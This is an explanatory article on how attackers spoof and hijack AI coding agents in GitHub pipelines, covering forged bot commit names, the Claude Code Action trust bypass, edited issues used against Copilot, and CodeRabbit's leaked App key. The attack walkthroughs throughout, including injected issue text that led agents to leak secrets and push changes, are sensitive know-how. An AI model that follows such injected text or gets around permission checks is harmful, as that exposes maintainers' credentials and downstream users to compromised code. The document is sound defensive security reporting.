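# Spoofing and hijacking of autonomous coding agents in software development pipelines

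## How coding agents work in a development pipeline and what authority they hold

A coding agent is a language model with tools that let it read files, run commands and change code over many steps without a person directing each one. Widely used examples are Claude Code from Anthropic, Codex from OpenAI, Gemini CLI from Google and GitHub Copilot. They review proposed changes, sort bug reports, fix failing tests and write new features. To do this work, they need some of the access a human developer has, often including the keys stored alongside a project's code and the right to change that code.

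An attacker can exploit that access in two ways. In spoofing, the attacker acts under the name, authority or credentials of a legitimate coding agent. In hijacking, the attacker makes a legitimate agent follow the attacker's instructions. Either can do harm well beyond the project, because other people download and run what it publishes.

### The parts of a pipeline

On GitHub, a site where developers store and share code, two people might maintain a small public library for reading calendar files. The library's repository holds all its files and the history of every change. Each recorded change, called a commit, carries an author's name, a date and a short message. Anyone with a GitHub account can open an issue, a public post that reports a bug or asks for a feature. A stranger cannot alter the files directly, but can make a copy of the repository, called a fork, commit a change there and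 open a pull request, which asks the maintainers to merge the change into the original. The maintainers have write access, so they can merge it or add commits of their own.

A CI/CD pipeline is the set of automated steps that build, test, publish and deploy software when a repository's code or issues change. GitHub's service for running these pipelines is GitHub Actions. A workflow is a file in the repository that defines which events start which steps, and with what permissions. A runner is the machine that executes those steps. According to Microsoft, it is usually a temporary virtual machine, though some organisations provide their own "self-hosted" runners. GitHub records an actor for every event, which is the account that caused it. Software can also be an actor through a GitHub App, a software identity that has its own permissions and a name shown with the suffix [bot].

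Workflows were built for fixed scripts. The calendar library's test workflow does the same thing on every pull request, whatever its description contains. Once a maintainer adds a coding agent to the workflow, the steps that follow depend on what the agent reads.

### One cycle of an agent

The model inside a coding agent only produces text. The harness, the ordinary software around the model, builds its prompt, runs its tool calls and enforces permissions. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this cycle for OpenAI's Codex. The harness first assembles a prompt from the vendor's standing instructions, a list of available tools, a description of which folders the agent may write to, guidance from the user's and the project's files, and finally the user's request. It then sends the prompt to the model. If the model requests a tool call, the harness runs it, appends the output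 to the prompt and sends the longer prompt back. The loop ends when the model returns a message without a tool call.

Suppose a maintainer of the calendar library asks an agent to fix a failing test. According to Anthropic's description of Claude Code, the agent would typically run the test suite, read the error, search for the relevant source files, read them, edit one and run the tests again. It uses each result to decide its next step. A single request can lead to hundreds of tool calls, according to Bolin. By the end of the run, the prompt contains one sentence from the maintainer and a lot of file contents and program output that the maintainer may never have read.

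Codex assigns every item in the prompt a role that indicates how much weight the model should give it. The roles, from highest to lowest priority, are system, developer, user and assistant. The model has been trained to follow this ranking, but it can still act on a sentence in a low-priority item. Hard limits have to come from the harness, which can refuse a tool call. However, a permission check usually examines the call itself and can't reliably determine which piece of text led the model to request it.

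### Three places where agents run

On a developer's machine, the agent acts with the developer's authority. Anthropic writes in its documentation, "If you can do it from the command line, Claude can too." This includes using any saved GitHub login, server key or cloud session that command-line programs can use without asking again. A sandbox, which confines a program to certain files and connections, limits this access, though sometimes less than users expect. The sandbox Bolin describes, for example, covers only Codex's own shell tool. Tools that the user connects through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for attaching outside services to a model, must enforce their own limits.

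In Claude Code's manual mode, the developer can oversee the agent directly because the harness asks before it edits a file or runs a shell command. Since version 2.1.283, however, interactive terminal sessions start by default in an automatic mode, in which a classifier reviews most actions in the background and blocks those it rates as risky. A developer who keeps this default will see many commands only after they have run, if at all.

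An agent in a vendor's cloud works with narrower credentials that the vendor issues to it. GitHub lists the restrictions on its Copilot cloud agent:

- Only people with write access can start it, and comments from anyone else never reach it.
- It can push to a single branch (a separate line of changes within the repository) and cannot approve or merge a pull request.
- A firewall restricts its internet access.
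- Workflows do not run on its code until someone with write access approves them.
- The person who requested the work cannot be the one who approves it.

Here a human reviews the agent's work at the end, in the pull request. This description of the defaults comes from GitHub itself, and users can relax several of them. They can let workflows run without manual approval. They can also set up automations that start the agent on a schedule or in response to an event, and they can let events from people without write access trigger these automations.

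An agent on a CI runner has whatever access the workflow's author gave it. According to Microsoft, that can include the repository's contents, a GitHub token, cloud credentials, and keys for publishing packages and using other companies' services. The Claude Code Action, Anthropic's packaged workflow step, reads the event that started the workflow, fetches the issue or pull request, builds a prompt from it and then runs Claude on the runner. No one needs to be present, and maintainers see a comment or a log afterwards. They can require a person to approve each run, which would stop many attacks. But Isbarov, Suleymanov and colleagues (2026) point out in *GitInject* that an approved run is still exposed to attack, and that requiring approval gives up the automatic service the project wanted.

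The same paper has the best available data on how common this arrangement is. In September 2026, a GitHub code search returned about 30,300 workflow files that referenced the Claude Code Action, 2,200 that referenced OpenAI's Codex Action and 1,600 that referenced Google's Gemini CLI Action. These counts include workflows that seldom or never run, and they don't show how many let a stranger start the agent. They also leave out agents that need no such workflow file. For example, Help Net Security's *GitHub Copilot brings multiple AI reviewers to the same code change* (2026) reports that GitHub's own AI reviewers reviewed 1.4 million pull requests in experiments on two of the product's tiers.

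### The credentials

Attacks on these agents repeatedly involve five kinds of credential. These differ mainly in who or what they identify and how much access they grant.

| Credential | What the holder can do | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Personal access token | Act as the person who created it, in every repository open to that person unless they narrowed the token | Until it expires or someone revokes it |
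| Installation token | Act as a GitHub App in the repositories where the App is installed | A short time, but the App can request another |
| GITHUB_TOKEN | Act as the GitHub Actions App in the one repository that contains the workflow | Until the job ends, and at most 6 hours on GitHub's own runners or 24 on self-hosted ones |
| OIDC token | Show an outside service which workflow is running in which repository, and get that service's credentials in exchange | A short time, though the credentials it buys may last longer |
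| Repository secret | Use whatever the maintainers stored, such as a publishing token or a model provider's API key | Until someone replaces or revokes the underlying key |

Nearly every agent on a runner holds a GITHUB_TOKEN. GitHub creates a new one at the start of each job, as an installation token for an App that GitHub installs on a repository when the owner turns Actions on. The workflow's settings determine whether the token can only read or also write. GitHub also limits the token so that, with two exceptions for manually dispatched events, nothing the agent does with it will start another workflow. A maintainer who wants the test workflow to run on the agent's commits therefore has a reason to give the agent a personal access token instead, which gives it much broader access.

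Help Net Security's *Check your GitHub repos* (2026) describes a campaign that came to light in November 2026, in which the security firm Aikido counted 4,837 compromised accounts opening test pull requests in 61,764 repositories. Of those pull requests, 10,431 went to repositories that the account did not own and could reach only as a collaborator or a member of an organisation. The campaign did not require a coding agent, but an agent that runs with a developer's token has the same access as someone who steals that token.

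Attackers can also steal repository secrets by altering workflows. PyPI (2025), the main index of Python packages, reported that attackers had altered workflows in many repositories to send out publishing tokens stored as GitHub secrets. The attackers got some of the tokens, but PyPI found no sign that they had used them on its site. In its security roadmap, GitHub (2026) acknowledged that secrets scoped to a whole repository or organisation are difficult to use safely.

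OpenID Connect (OIDC) tokens remove the need for a stored key. The runner presents a signed statement identifying its repository and workflow, and a cloud provider such as Amazon Web Services (AWS) returns temporary credentials. The statement can be true and still help an attacker who has added a workflow to a trusted repository. In Help Net Security's *Private repos still leak secrets to Gheist, a stolen GitHub token campaign* (2026), researchers at the security firm Wiz describe thieves who used stolen GitHub tokens to plant workflows on new branches of private repositories. AWS logs then showed these workflows running in the victims' repositories and taking on cloud roles.

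### Why one trigger withholds secrets and its near-twin does not

Two GitHub triggers, `pull_request` and `pull_request_target`, start a workflow when someone opens a pull request. With `pull_request`, the workflow file comes from the proposed change, so a stranger who sends the calendar library a pull request from a fork could have rewritten the workflow. GitHub's *Securely using pull_request_target* explains that the platform therefore allows forks only a read-only GITHUB_TOKEN and withholds every other secret.

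This protection also blocked harmless chores, such as labeling a stranger's pull request or commenting on it, because a workflow with a read-only token cannot do either. GitHub said it added the `pull_request_target` trigger to allow them. With this trigger, the workflow file comes from the library's own default branch, which only people with write access can change. Because GitHub trusts this file, it gives the workflow access to the secrets and a token that can write.

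The reasoning holds only if the workflow reads the stranger's files without running them. If the workflow downloads the proposed code and builds or tests it, that code runs with access to the library's secrets. Security researchers call this a "pwn request". Other triggers that give a workflow access to secrets, such as a new comment on an issue, carry the same risk if the workflow fetches and runs a fork's code.

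An AI reviewer makes the choice between `pull_request` and `pull_request_target` harder because it needs its provider's API key to run. The key is normally a repository secret, which `pull_request` does not make available to workflows triggered from forks. A project that wants automatic review of outside contributions is therefore pushed towards `pull_request_target`. Isbarov and colleagues call it the natural configuration for that purpose, and had to switch Google's sample workflow to it before they could test attacks from forks. Agents also undermine the older assumption that untrusted code is harmless until a runner executes it, because plain English text from a stranger can affect an agent as soon as the agent reads it.

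GitHub spent much of 2026 tightening these defaults. In June, GitHub (2026) released a version of its standard download step that blocks the most common unsafe patterns. The same day, GitHub (2026) introduced rules that let an organisation decide which actors and events may start workflows. Previously, anyone with write access could start them. GitHub announced a larger change in *pull_request_target blocked by default December 2* (2026). From that date, it would block the trigger in public repositories unless the owner had set a policy allowing it. GitHub had first planned this for 2 November. Private repositories are exempt, and a project that depends on its AI reviewer can allow the trigger again.

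### Prompt injection and the lethal trifecta

Prompt injection means placing instructions in content that a model reads as data, and the model then follows them. The programmer Simon Willison named it after SQL injection, an older attack in which a database runs commands typed into a form. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) explains that the operator's instructions and text from a web page end up in one sequence of tokens, and the model cannot reliably tell which to obey. This explanation closely fits the Codex cycle. Willison distinguishes prompt injection, in which the user is usually the victim, from jailbreaking, in which a user persuades a model to break its own rules.

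Isbarov and colleagues found that frontier models increasingly resist instructions placed in the text of a pull request, but the same models often followed the instructions when they arrived in a file that the harness loads as the project owner's guidance. This resistance makes a successful attack less likely but does not rule it out.

Willison's "lethal trifecta" is a test of whether a successful injection can steal data. An agent is exposed if it can access private data, reads untrusted content and can communicate externally. An agent that reviews pull requests for the calendar library can easily meet all three conditions. The runner holds the token and the API key, strangers can write anything in an issue or a pull request, and the agent's job is to post comments on a public page. An attacker therefore needs no hidden channel and can read the stolen key in the agent's review.

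The trifecta concerns data theft, but a coding agent can also do damage without leaking anything. Microsoft found a public repository in which an issue disguised as a feature request steered an AI triage bot into adding malicious HTML to a documentation page and opening a pull request with the change. To cover such cases, the "Agents Rule of Two", which Microsoft recommends, widens the third condition to include changing state as well as communicating externally. It advises that no AI workflow should meet all three conditions at once. This version is more useful for agents whose purpose is to change code, but it is hard to follow because a public project's coding agent exists to read what outsiders send and act on it.

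### Spoofing and hijacking in the same repository

Suppose the calendar library's maintainers have used an agent for a year. It opens several pull requests a week, and the maintainers now skim them.

In a spoofing attack, for example, someone steals a maintainer's personal access token and pushes a change to the build script with the agent's name in the commit's author field. Another maintainer takes it for a routine commit from the agent and doesn't look further. No model runs during this attack, which requires a credential and relies on people or software trusting the author name.

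In a hijacking attack, someone with only an ordinary GitHub account opens an issue about a date-formatting bug. Below the description, they include an instruction to make the same change to the build script. The web page does not display this instruction, but the agent reads it, makes the change and opens a pull request. Unlike in a spoofing attack, the agent's name on the commit is accurate.

So a defence against one may do nothing about the other. GitHub signs the Copilot cloud agent's commits and shows them as "Verified". The missing signature would expose the spoofed commit if somebody noticed it, but the hijacked agent's commit would be signed as usual because the agent wrote it. Stopping the hijack depends instead on what the agent may read, which tools it has and who reviews its work before it merges.

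Hijacking an agent can also let an attacker spoof it. If the hidden passage had told the agent to post its installation token in a comment, the attacker could have copied the token and acted on GitHub as the agent until the token expired. GitHub would have recorded the agent's App as the actor for everything the attacker did.

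## Forging an agent's name on commits

The simplest way to spoof a coding agent is to enter its name as the author of a commit. Developers usually make commits on their own machines with Git, the program that tracks a project's history, and then push them to GitHub. Git lets them name anyone as the author. When they push a commit, GitHub checks whether the account or token they use has write access, but not whether it belongs to the named author.

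A false name therefore gives an attacker no access. A stranger who writes "claude" on a commit still needs a stolen credential or a maintainer willing to merge the commit to get it into the calendar library. The name only makes the change look routine to anyone who reads the history later.

### What GitHub checks and what it only displays

GitHub shows the name, email address and photo of Guillermo Rauch, chief executive of the software company Vercel, on a commit he didn't write. The commit appears at a web address belonging to actions/checkout, the standard step workflows use to download a project's code, although nobody merged it into that project. ramimac.me's *GitHub Commit Autopsy* explains that the forger made the commit in a fork. GitHub shares stored commits between a repository and its forks, so a reader can open a fork's commit under the original project's address.

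Most of what a reader sees on such a page is text that the forger supplied.

| Item | Where it comes from | What it establishes |
|---|---|---|
| Names and email addresses of the author and committer | Whoever makes the commit types them in | Nothing |
| Photo and profile link | GitHub looks up the email address | That the address belongs to somebody, who may have had no part in the commit |
| Date | The committer's computer, which can supply any date | Nothing |
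| Message, including co-author lines | Whoever makes the commit types it in | Nothing |
| Hash, the commit's long identifying number | Git calculates it from the commit's contents | That the contents are unchanged, but not who wrote them |
| Signature | A private key held by a developer, a bot's operator or GitHub | That the signer could use that key |
| Actor | GitHub records whose credential made the push | Which account the credential belongs to, but not who was using it |

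A co-author line at the end of a commit message credits a second contributor, and developers often use one to credit Claude or Copilot. An attacker can add the same line to a commit that no agent helped write.

The actor is the best check on a false author name, but it isn't part of the commit, so an investigator has to find it elsewhere, for example in the record of a workflow that the push started.

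A commit can include a signature, which the signer's software creates from the commit's contents and a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can check it. GitHub shows a "Verified" badge if the signature matches a key registered on its site. Most commits are unsigned for ordinary reasons, such as a developer never setting up a key or a bot not signing, and by default GitHub shows no badge on them. A missing badge on an agent's commit is therefore easy to overlook.

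If a user turns on GitHub's vigilant mode, GitHub marks unsigned commits under that user's name as "Unverified". The calendar library's maintainers could use it to protect their own names, but they couldn't turn it on for an agent's account.

### Malicious commits under automated names

In 2026, attackers used such names at scale. On 29 April, a self-spreading program called Mini Shai-Hulud appeared in four packages on npm, the main index of JavaScript packages. Developers use these four packages to build applications with tools from SAP, a business software company. The program stole credentials from machines that installed the packages, then used stolen GitHub tokens to copy itself into other repositories. It also added settings files that would run it when someone opened the project in an editor or a coding agent.

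In *A Mini Shai-Hulud Has Appeared*, Likhith (2026) decoded the program for the security firm StepSecurity. The committer's name, "claude", was hardcoded, as were an email address at GitHub's no-reply domain and a message about updating dependencies. The program could fetch up to 50 branches of a repository and commit to any where branch protection didn't prevent it.

It used a different disguise when it planted a workflow to collect a repository's secrets. It listed the committer as dependabot[bot], the identity of GitHub's tool for proposing dependency updates. The new branch's name began with "dependabout", so a reader could easily mistake it for one of Dependabot's own.

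A related worm, Miasma, used the name of GitHub's automation service. On 3 June, it pushed the same malicious change to five repositories belonging to the developer Ionut-Cristian Florescu. According to SafeDep's *Miasma Worm Targets AI Coding Agents via GitHub Repos* (2026), the pushes took place between 22:38:51 and 22:39:40 UTC. Each commit was unsigned and named github-actions as its author. The message again described a dependency update, and it included a tag telling GitHub not to start any workflows. As a result, the project's tests did not draw attention to the change, and there was no workflow record that might name the pushing account.

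SafeDep, a security firm, could not confirm whether a stolen token or a real workflow had produced the commits. Ordinary bots often leave their commits unsigned, so the missing signature does not rule out genuine GitHub automation, although *The Bot That Never Was* (Florescu, 2026) argues that it does. Florescu's stronger evidence is that his only workflow had a token that could read the repositories' contents but not change them, and that nobody had edited the workflow since 13 May. A stolen credential is therefore the more likely explanation, and SafeDep also leans towards it. SafeDep also found that an account used to store stolen data had created a new repository about 25 seconds before the first push.

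The five repositories were a small part of the campaign. SafeDep found 123 repositories with the same planted settings for Claude Code and Gemini CLI, and its search covered only default branches that GitHub had indexed. Not all the commits carried a bot's name. In Microsoft's Azure/durabletask repository, the attacker used a contributor's stolen token, put that contributor's name on the commit, and backdated it to 2020. A person's name suited that attack better because the commit was meant to blend into the history of a dormant branch.

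A third campaign, Megalodon, reportedly made 5,718 commits to 5,561 repositories in under six hours, using forged names that resembled those of CI bots. If those counts are right, it averaged more than one commit every four seconds, and nearly every repository received just one, so its maintainers had only a single unfamiliar commit to notice.

It is harder to say how much the names helped, because none of the analyses of Mini Shai-Hulud or Miasma measured whether reviewers were less suspicious of a bot's commit. Florescu's case doesn't show that they were, because the commits went straight into his projects without review. They arrived at 01:38 in Bucharest, where he lives, and he found them that morning after an email about a changed password led him to check his account. The disguise may have mattered more to other people who used the repositories, but that is a guess.

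### Whether the SAP attackers used Claude Code or only its name

The commits that compromised SAP's own repository also named "claude" as their author. They changed the workflow that publishes SAP's packages so that the attacker could obtain a publishing token. Security firms disagree about how the attacker pushed the commits.

Mend's *Shai-Hulud Strikes SAP* (2026) reports that the malware found Claude Code's GitHub integration on an infected developer's machine and used the integration's access to push the commits, without needing a separate GitHub token. If so, the malware took over access that the developer had granted to a legitimate agent, as well as forging the agent's name. Withdrawing that access would then have stopped the commits.

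SafeDep's *Mini Shai Hulud and SAP Compromise* (2026) provides the best evidence that the malware did not push with the installation token of a Claude GitHub App. A push at 12:13 UTC started a run of the release workflow, and GitHub recorded the actor as an SAP developer's account, which had contributed to several SAP projects since 2025. If the malware had used the App's token, GitHub would have recorded the App instead. The commit that started the run named "claude" as its author, and GitHub reported that it had no verified signature.

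Mend bases its account on the commit author's email address, which it describes as the identity of Claude's GitHub App. But anyone can put that address on a commit, and it lacks the [bot] suffix that marks an App. The six compressed items that Mend lists as extracted from the malware include a settings file that makes Claude Code restart the malware, but nothing that uses Claude Code's access to GitHub. Mend publishes no log of the agent making a push, and it agrees that the commits were unsigned.

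Likhith likewise says that the attacker compromised the developer's account and calls the "claude" author a spoofed identity. Raj and Plate (2026), writing for the security firm Endor Labs in *Mini Shai-Hulud*, reach the same conclusion, but they draw partly on StepSecurity's work, so their confirmation isn't fully independent. SAP's statement, quoted in Phoenix Security's *Mini Shai-Hulud* (2026), says that "an unauthorized actor pushed malicious commits". The quoted passage doesn't mention a coding agent.

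This evidence has two gaps. The first malicious commit reached the repository at 11:23, but the actor record SafeDep found covers only the push 50 minutes later. SafeDep also found just one run of the release workflow that day, even though the first of the three packages from this repository was on npm by 11:26. The attacker may have used an earlier run that SafeDep didn't find, or obtained the publishing credential some other way.

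The other gap is that an agent on a developer's machine can push with the developer's saved login, and GitHub would then record the developer as the actor. The record therefore doesn't rule out malware that told a local copy of Claude Code to make the push. But nothing in the published analyses shows this happening, and malware that already had the developer's login would not have needed the agent. The evidence supports a compromised developer account, with Claude's name typed on the commits.

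### What a "Verified" badge proves

A valid signature shows that someone with access to a particular key signed the commit and that its contents haven't changed since. As ramimac.me points out, GitHub's badge doesn't show whether someone has stolen the key. It also doesn't show whether the change is safe.

GitHub signs many verified commits with its own key. When a developer merges a pull request on the website, GitHub creates the commit and signs it. In Florescu's own commit history, the commits he made on his machine are unsigned, while his merges on the website carry the badge and list "GitHub" as the committer. A program can get the same signature by creating a commit through one of GitHub's APIs. GitHub accepts the request because it includes a valid token, so someone who steals the token can get signed commits too.

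*GitHub Copilot and Signed Commits* describes how, in June 2025, its author copied Copilot's identity from an earlier commit and made a new one that looked like the agent's work. Copilot did not yet sign its commits, so a missing signature could not identify the forgery. The author's organisation required signatures, and the author had to turn that rule off before accepting the agent's pull request.

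Commits by the Copilot cloud agent now carry a signature, which GitHub says gives confidence that Copilot made the commit and that nobody has altered it. Each commit also lists the person who requested the work as co-author, and its message links to a log of the agent's session. A forger could copy the co-author line and the link, but an administrator can check the change against the log itself.

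Someone who steals a developer's token could presumably still get a genuine Copilot commit by asking the agent to write the malicious change. The commit would be correctly signed and would list the developer as co-author, so GitHub's rule that the requester cannot approve the resulting pull request would matter more than the badge.

When a thief creates a commit through GitHub's API, the signature shows only that GitHub created the commit for someone with a working token, not that an agent was involved. The badge looks the same whether an agent or a thief made the commit, so a reviewer has to check whose signature it is and whether a matching agent session exists.

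It is less clear whether GitHub signed any "claude" commits. It did not sign the ones in SAP's repository. Likhith found that the April malware could also create commits through the interface whose commits GitHub signs, but doesn't report a signed "claude" commit from that wave. Florescu found the same capability in Miasma, although the commits in his repositories were unsigned.

The claim that some commits were signed concerns a later wave, which began on 4 August and spread to 434 npm packages. Aguirre (2026), in *The Worm That Signed Its Commits "Claude"*, examined the worm's code for the security firm Safety and found the "claude" author text among the strings it uses to build commits through this interface. He concludes that the malicious commits carried Claude's name and a "Verified" badge, with GitHub as the signer. If he is right, they were more convincing than the April ones, although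 Anthropic had no part in signing them.

Aguirre's claim that GitHub signed commits under Claude's name is plausible, but it will remain unproven until someone publishes one of these commits with its signature details. He inferred it from decoded text without tracing the program as it ran, and he doesn't give an example of a signed commit. The claim also depends on whether GitHub lets a program choose the author when it requests a signed commit. If GitHub instead fills in the token's owner, the badge would appear beside the victim's name, and the "claude" text would have to belong to another part of the program or to a co-author line.

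Aguirre also cites Aikido's analysis of the August worm, which could commit to as many as 50 branches in a repository but skipped those reserved for Dependabot and Copilot. According to Aguirre, the worm skipped them because people often discard bots' branches, whereas changes on other branches are more likely to reach the finished software.

Mend recommends accepting only verified commits to workflow files, and says this would have blocked the changes to SAP's release workflow. It would have blocked those commits because they were unverified, but malware that can request GitHub's signature could satisfy the rule using the same stolen account. A signature requirement stops an attacker who can only put an agent's name on a commit, but gives much less protection against one who has a token that can be used to get commits signed by GitHub.

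## Defeating the checks on who may command an agent or act as one

A forged author name gives an attacker no control over the agent. To control it, an outsider has to pass the check on who may start it. To act as the agent on GitHub, the outsider needs one of its credentials.

On a CI runner, the check happens at the start of each run. When someone opens an issue in the calendar library, GitHub passes the workflow an event record that names the actor. The harness looks up the actor and decides whether to start the agent. The agent uses its own credentials, not the actor's, so someone who can only open issues may be able to trigger a program that can rewrite the code.

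Security engineers call this a confused-deputy problem. Biometric Update's *A verified user doesn’t give an AI agent unlimited authority* describes the deputy as a trusted component that someone steers into using its privileges for the wrong party. An agent takes part of its task from the text of the event that triggers it, so anyone allowed to start the agent can also largely direct it.

### How any GitHub App could pass as a trusted bot

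By default, the Claude Code Action is supposed to run only for people with write access to the repository. RyotaK, a researcher at the security firm GMO Flatt Security, found that an outsider could get around this rule because the Action checked the permissions of human accounts but let through any actor whose name ended in [bot] (*Poisoning Claude Code*, 2026).

The suffix shows only that the actor is a GitHub App. The Action trusted Apps on the assumption that maintainers had installed them in their repositories. But anyone can register an App, and it can open an issue or a pull request in any public repository, even if the maintainers have never installed it. An attacker could register an App, install it on their own repository to get an installation token, and use that token to open an issue in the calendar library. GitHub would correctly record the App as the actor, and the Action would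 wrongly trust it.

This worked only in the Action's agent mode, where the workflow file supplies the prompt. In tag mode, where people call the agent by mentioning @claude, the Action also checked with GitHub that the actor was a human user.

Getting past the check only delivered the attacker's text to the model, so RyotaK still had to mislead the model. His example was a workflow that sorted new issues in Claude Code's own repository. The workflow had Claude fetch each issue with a tool, and RyotaK wrote an issue that looked like an error message from that tool. Claude responded as if the fetch had failed and tried to recover by running commands in the message. According to The Hacker News, RyotaK refined the wording until this worked, and had to get around a guard that blocked simple attempts to read the runner's secrets.

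The commands read those secrets from the environment variables of the running process. Claude also had permission to edit issues, as a triage agent reasonably might, and RyotaK used that permission to have Claude write the secrets into the public issue.

### Trading leaked credentials for the agent's own token

The most valuable of these secrets were a web address and a credential that together let a workflow request an OIDC token. The Action uses them itself at the start of a normal run:

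1. It sends the credential to the address, and GitHub returns an OIDC token.
2. It sends the OIDC token to Anthropic's server.
3. The server verifies the OIDC token and returns an installation token for the Claude GitHub App.

An attacker who had copied the address and the credential could repeat all three steps. The OIDC token would be genuine, and Anthropic could not tell from it that the attacker was presenting it.

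The resulting installation token could write to the repository's code, issues, pull requests and workflows. An attacker who had hijacked Claude could then use the token to spoof Claude.

The Action's own repository used a similar workflow, so an attacker could have changed the Action's code and reached the projects that run it, including Anthropic's. The Hacker News reports that RyotaK demonstrated the attack only in his own test repositories, and that there is no public sign of anyone using this exact path against a live target.

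RyotaK reported the bypass on 12 January 2026, and Anthropic fixed it on 16 January by extending the human-user check to agent mode. Anthropic rated RyotaK's findings 7.8 out of 10 on CVSS 4.0, a standard scale for the severity of software flaws. It paid him $3,800, plus $1,000 for later bypasses. He published his account on 1 June.

### A setting that let everyone in

On 17 January, RyotaK reported a problem that did not require an App. A setting called `allowed_non_write_users` lets a project waive the write-access rule for people it names, or for everyone. In its documentation, Anthropic called the setting risky and recommended it only for workflows with very limited permissions, such as those that label issues. But Anthropic's example of such a workflow was open to everyone, and many projects copied it.

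RyotaK showed that even a labelling workflow had enough access to be dangerous. The workflow held the project's Anthropic API key and a token that could edit other people's issues. Claude also posted a summary of its work on a public page by default, so an attacker could open an issue that tricked Claude into including the token there.

That token could not change code. But the attacker could wait for a maintainer to open an issue asking Claude for help, then use the stolen token to edit the issue before Claude read it. The maintainer's issue would start a second workflow, the default one for people with write access. The check would pass because a maintainer had opened the issue, and Claude would treat the edited text as the maintainer's request. That workflow could request OIDC tokens, so the attacker could tell Claude to leak the same two values as before and exchange them for write access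 to the whole repository.

Anthropic responded with several changes:

- It turned off the public summaries by default.
- It restricted what Claude could pass to GitHub's command-line program, which an attacker could have used to send secrets to another site.
- It removed secrets from the environment of the processes that Claude starts.
- It made the Action ignore issues and comments that someone had edited after the workflow started.

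Fixing this took several rounds between February and April because RyotaK kept finding ways around the fixes. Meanwhile, attackers exploited a similar misconfiguration at Cline, which makes another coding agent. RyotaK says the fixes arrived in version 1.0.94 of the Action, but he still advises against the setting, even in workflows with no obvious way to leak data. He says he has reported around 50 ways to get past Claude Code's permission system and run commands. A project that opens its agent to everyone relies largely on that permission system to keep a stranger's text from running commands on the runner.

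### Changing the request after somebody has approved it

The edited issue is an example of a time-of-check to time-of-use flaw, in which a program checks one version of something and then acts on another. Coding agents are especially exposed because several seconds often pass after approval before the agent reads the issue, and on a public site other people can still edit it in that time.

GitHub's Copilot agent had this flaw when it launched in public preview on 19 May 2025. adnanthekhan, in *Copilot or Coconspirator*, describes an attack that needed only a GitHub account and a maintainer willing to give Copilot a stranger's feature request:

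1. The attacker opens an ordinary request, and the maintainer reads it and assigns it to Copilot.
2. Before Copilot reads the issue, the attacker adds instructions to it, hidden in the address of a link.
3. Copilot reads the new version and adds a workflow of the attacker's design to its branch.
4. The attacker restores the original text and deletes the edit from the issue's history.

GitHub's rule that a person must approve Copilot's workflow runs should have prevented this, but the rule depended on who triggered the run. The attacker could avoid it by opening a pull request against Copilot's branch. At the time, the `pull_request_target` trigger could take the workflow file from that branch. A new workflow there would then run the attacker's code with the trigger's privileged access. Since December 2025, GitHub has taken the workflow file only from the default branch.

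Both checks returned the correct result. The maintainer was allowed to start Copilot, and the person who triggered the workflow was not Copilot, but neither check covered what the attacker had changed.

GitHub does not count prompt injection alone as a vulnerability, because it expects the person who assigns an issue to read it first. Reading it would not have helped here, because the malicious text did not exist when the maintainer assigned the issue. adnanthekhan reported the flaw on 21 May and describes it as a High severity finding. GitHub accepted the report, closed the trigger within two days and fixed the race condition in July. François Proulx of Boost Security independently found the same flaw a few days after the first report, so an attacker could presumably have found it too. adnanthekhan also reported another route, which still worked when the researcher tested it on 2 December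 2025. The details of that report remained private.

A subtler version appeared the following year in a Claude Code Action control meant to prevent this. By version 1.0.185, the Action excluded comments written or edited after the event that started the run. Jha reports in *How a Triage User Injects Into a Claude Code Action Write Run* that the security firm CodeAnt AI found a way to move that cutoff.

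The flaw affected workflows that start when someone puts a particular label on an issue. The Action checked the permissions of the actor named in the original event. It set the cutoff to the most recent time anyone had applied that label, according to the issue's history, without checking whether that person was the same actor.

The attacker in CodeAnt's test was a collaborator with GitHub's triage role, who can comment and manage labels but can't change code or start Claude. The test followed this sequence:

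| Time | What happened | Effect on the run |
|---|---|---|
| 09:59 | A maintainer's task was already in the issue | Claude should read it |
| 10:01 | The maintainer applied the label | The permission check passed, and the cutoff should have been 10:01 |
| 10:02 | The triage collaborator posted a comment | Claude should not have seen it |
| 10:03 | The same collaborator removed the label and applied it again | The cutoff moved to 10:03, so the comment entered the prompt |

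The maintainer had asked Claude to copy the latest release-approval value into a file, and the comment supplied a false value. Claude wrote the false value to the file, then committed and pushed the change. Training a model to resist injected instructions would not have helped, because the only instruction came from the maintainer.

CodeAnt ran the test three times, along with matched versions that each changed one condition. The comment stayed out of the prompt when the collaborator used a different label, and when CodeAnt made the search accept only the maintainer's own label event. This is good evidence that the search caused the problem. The tests used simulated GitHub responses, a local repository and a model fixture on the same machine, so they are stronger evidence of what the Action would let through than of how a live model would behave.

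A real attack would also need a collaborator with the triage role, a run that had not finished collecting comments, and a task in which the added data mattered. Anthropic rated the flaw 7.5. CodeAnt reported it on 5 August 2026 and knew of no fixed version as of 24 August.

Jha recommends carrying the identity of the approved event through the run, from the permission check to the finished prompt. Checking that the two actors match would have stopped the tested attack, but Jha does not consider this a complete fix because one person can trigger several events. The approval has to cover a fixed set of inputs as well as a person.

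### Stealing the key behind every customer's token

All of these attacks gain access to one repository at a time. A vendor whose GitHub App serves many customers has a private key that identifies it to GitHub as the App's operator. With that key, it can create an installation token for any customer. In the Claude exchange, Anthropic's server issued the token, so the runner never needed the App's private key. The credentials that leaked from one project's runner gave access only to that project.

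The private key for CodeRabbit's GitHub App was easier to reach. CodeRabbit runs an AI reviewer for pull requests, and its App was the most installed in GitHub's AI assistance category. *How We Exploited CodeRabbit* (Amiet, 2025) describes how the security firm Kudelski Security got the key from one of CodeRabbit's production servers.

CodeRabbit ran dozens of conventional code-checking tools alongside its model. One of these, Rubocop, checks Ruby programs and can load extra code named in a settings file. Amiet signed up for a free trial and opened a pull request containing a short program and a settings file that named it. CodeRabbit's server ran the program, which sent back the server's environment variables. These included the private key, the company's database password, and its API keys for Anthropic and OpenAI.

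CodeRabbit's model reviewed the pull request and warned of a critical security risk, while another part of the service ran the code. The attack did not involve prompt injection. The company had an isolated environment for tools like Rubocop, but Rubocop was running outside it.

An attacker with the key could have listed the customers of CodeRabbit's App and created a token for each. The tokens could read private repositories, change code and replace the files users download from a project's releases. They could not edit workflow files, because CodeRabbit had never asked customers for that permission. GitHub would presumably have named CodeRabbit's App as the actor each time, so checking the actor, the most reliable way to spot a forged commit, would have identified the real agent as the source.

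Amiet's figure of a million repositories probably overstates how many this key could access. It comes from CodeRabbit's website and likely includes repositories on GitLab and other platforms, where a GitHub key doesn't work. The number of GitHub installations, over 80,000, is a better guide, though one installation can cover many repositories. Amiet tried the key on only a couple of installations to avoid disrupting the service.

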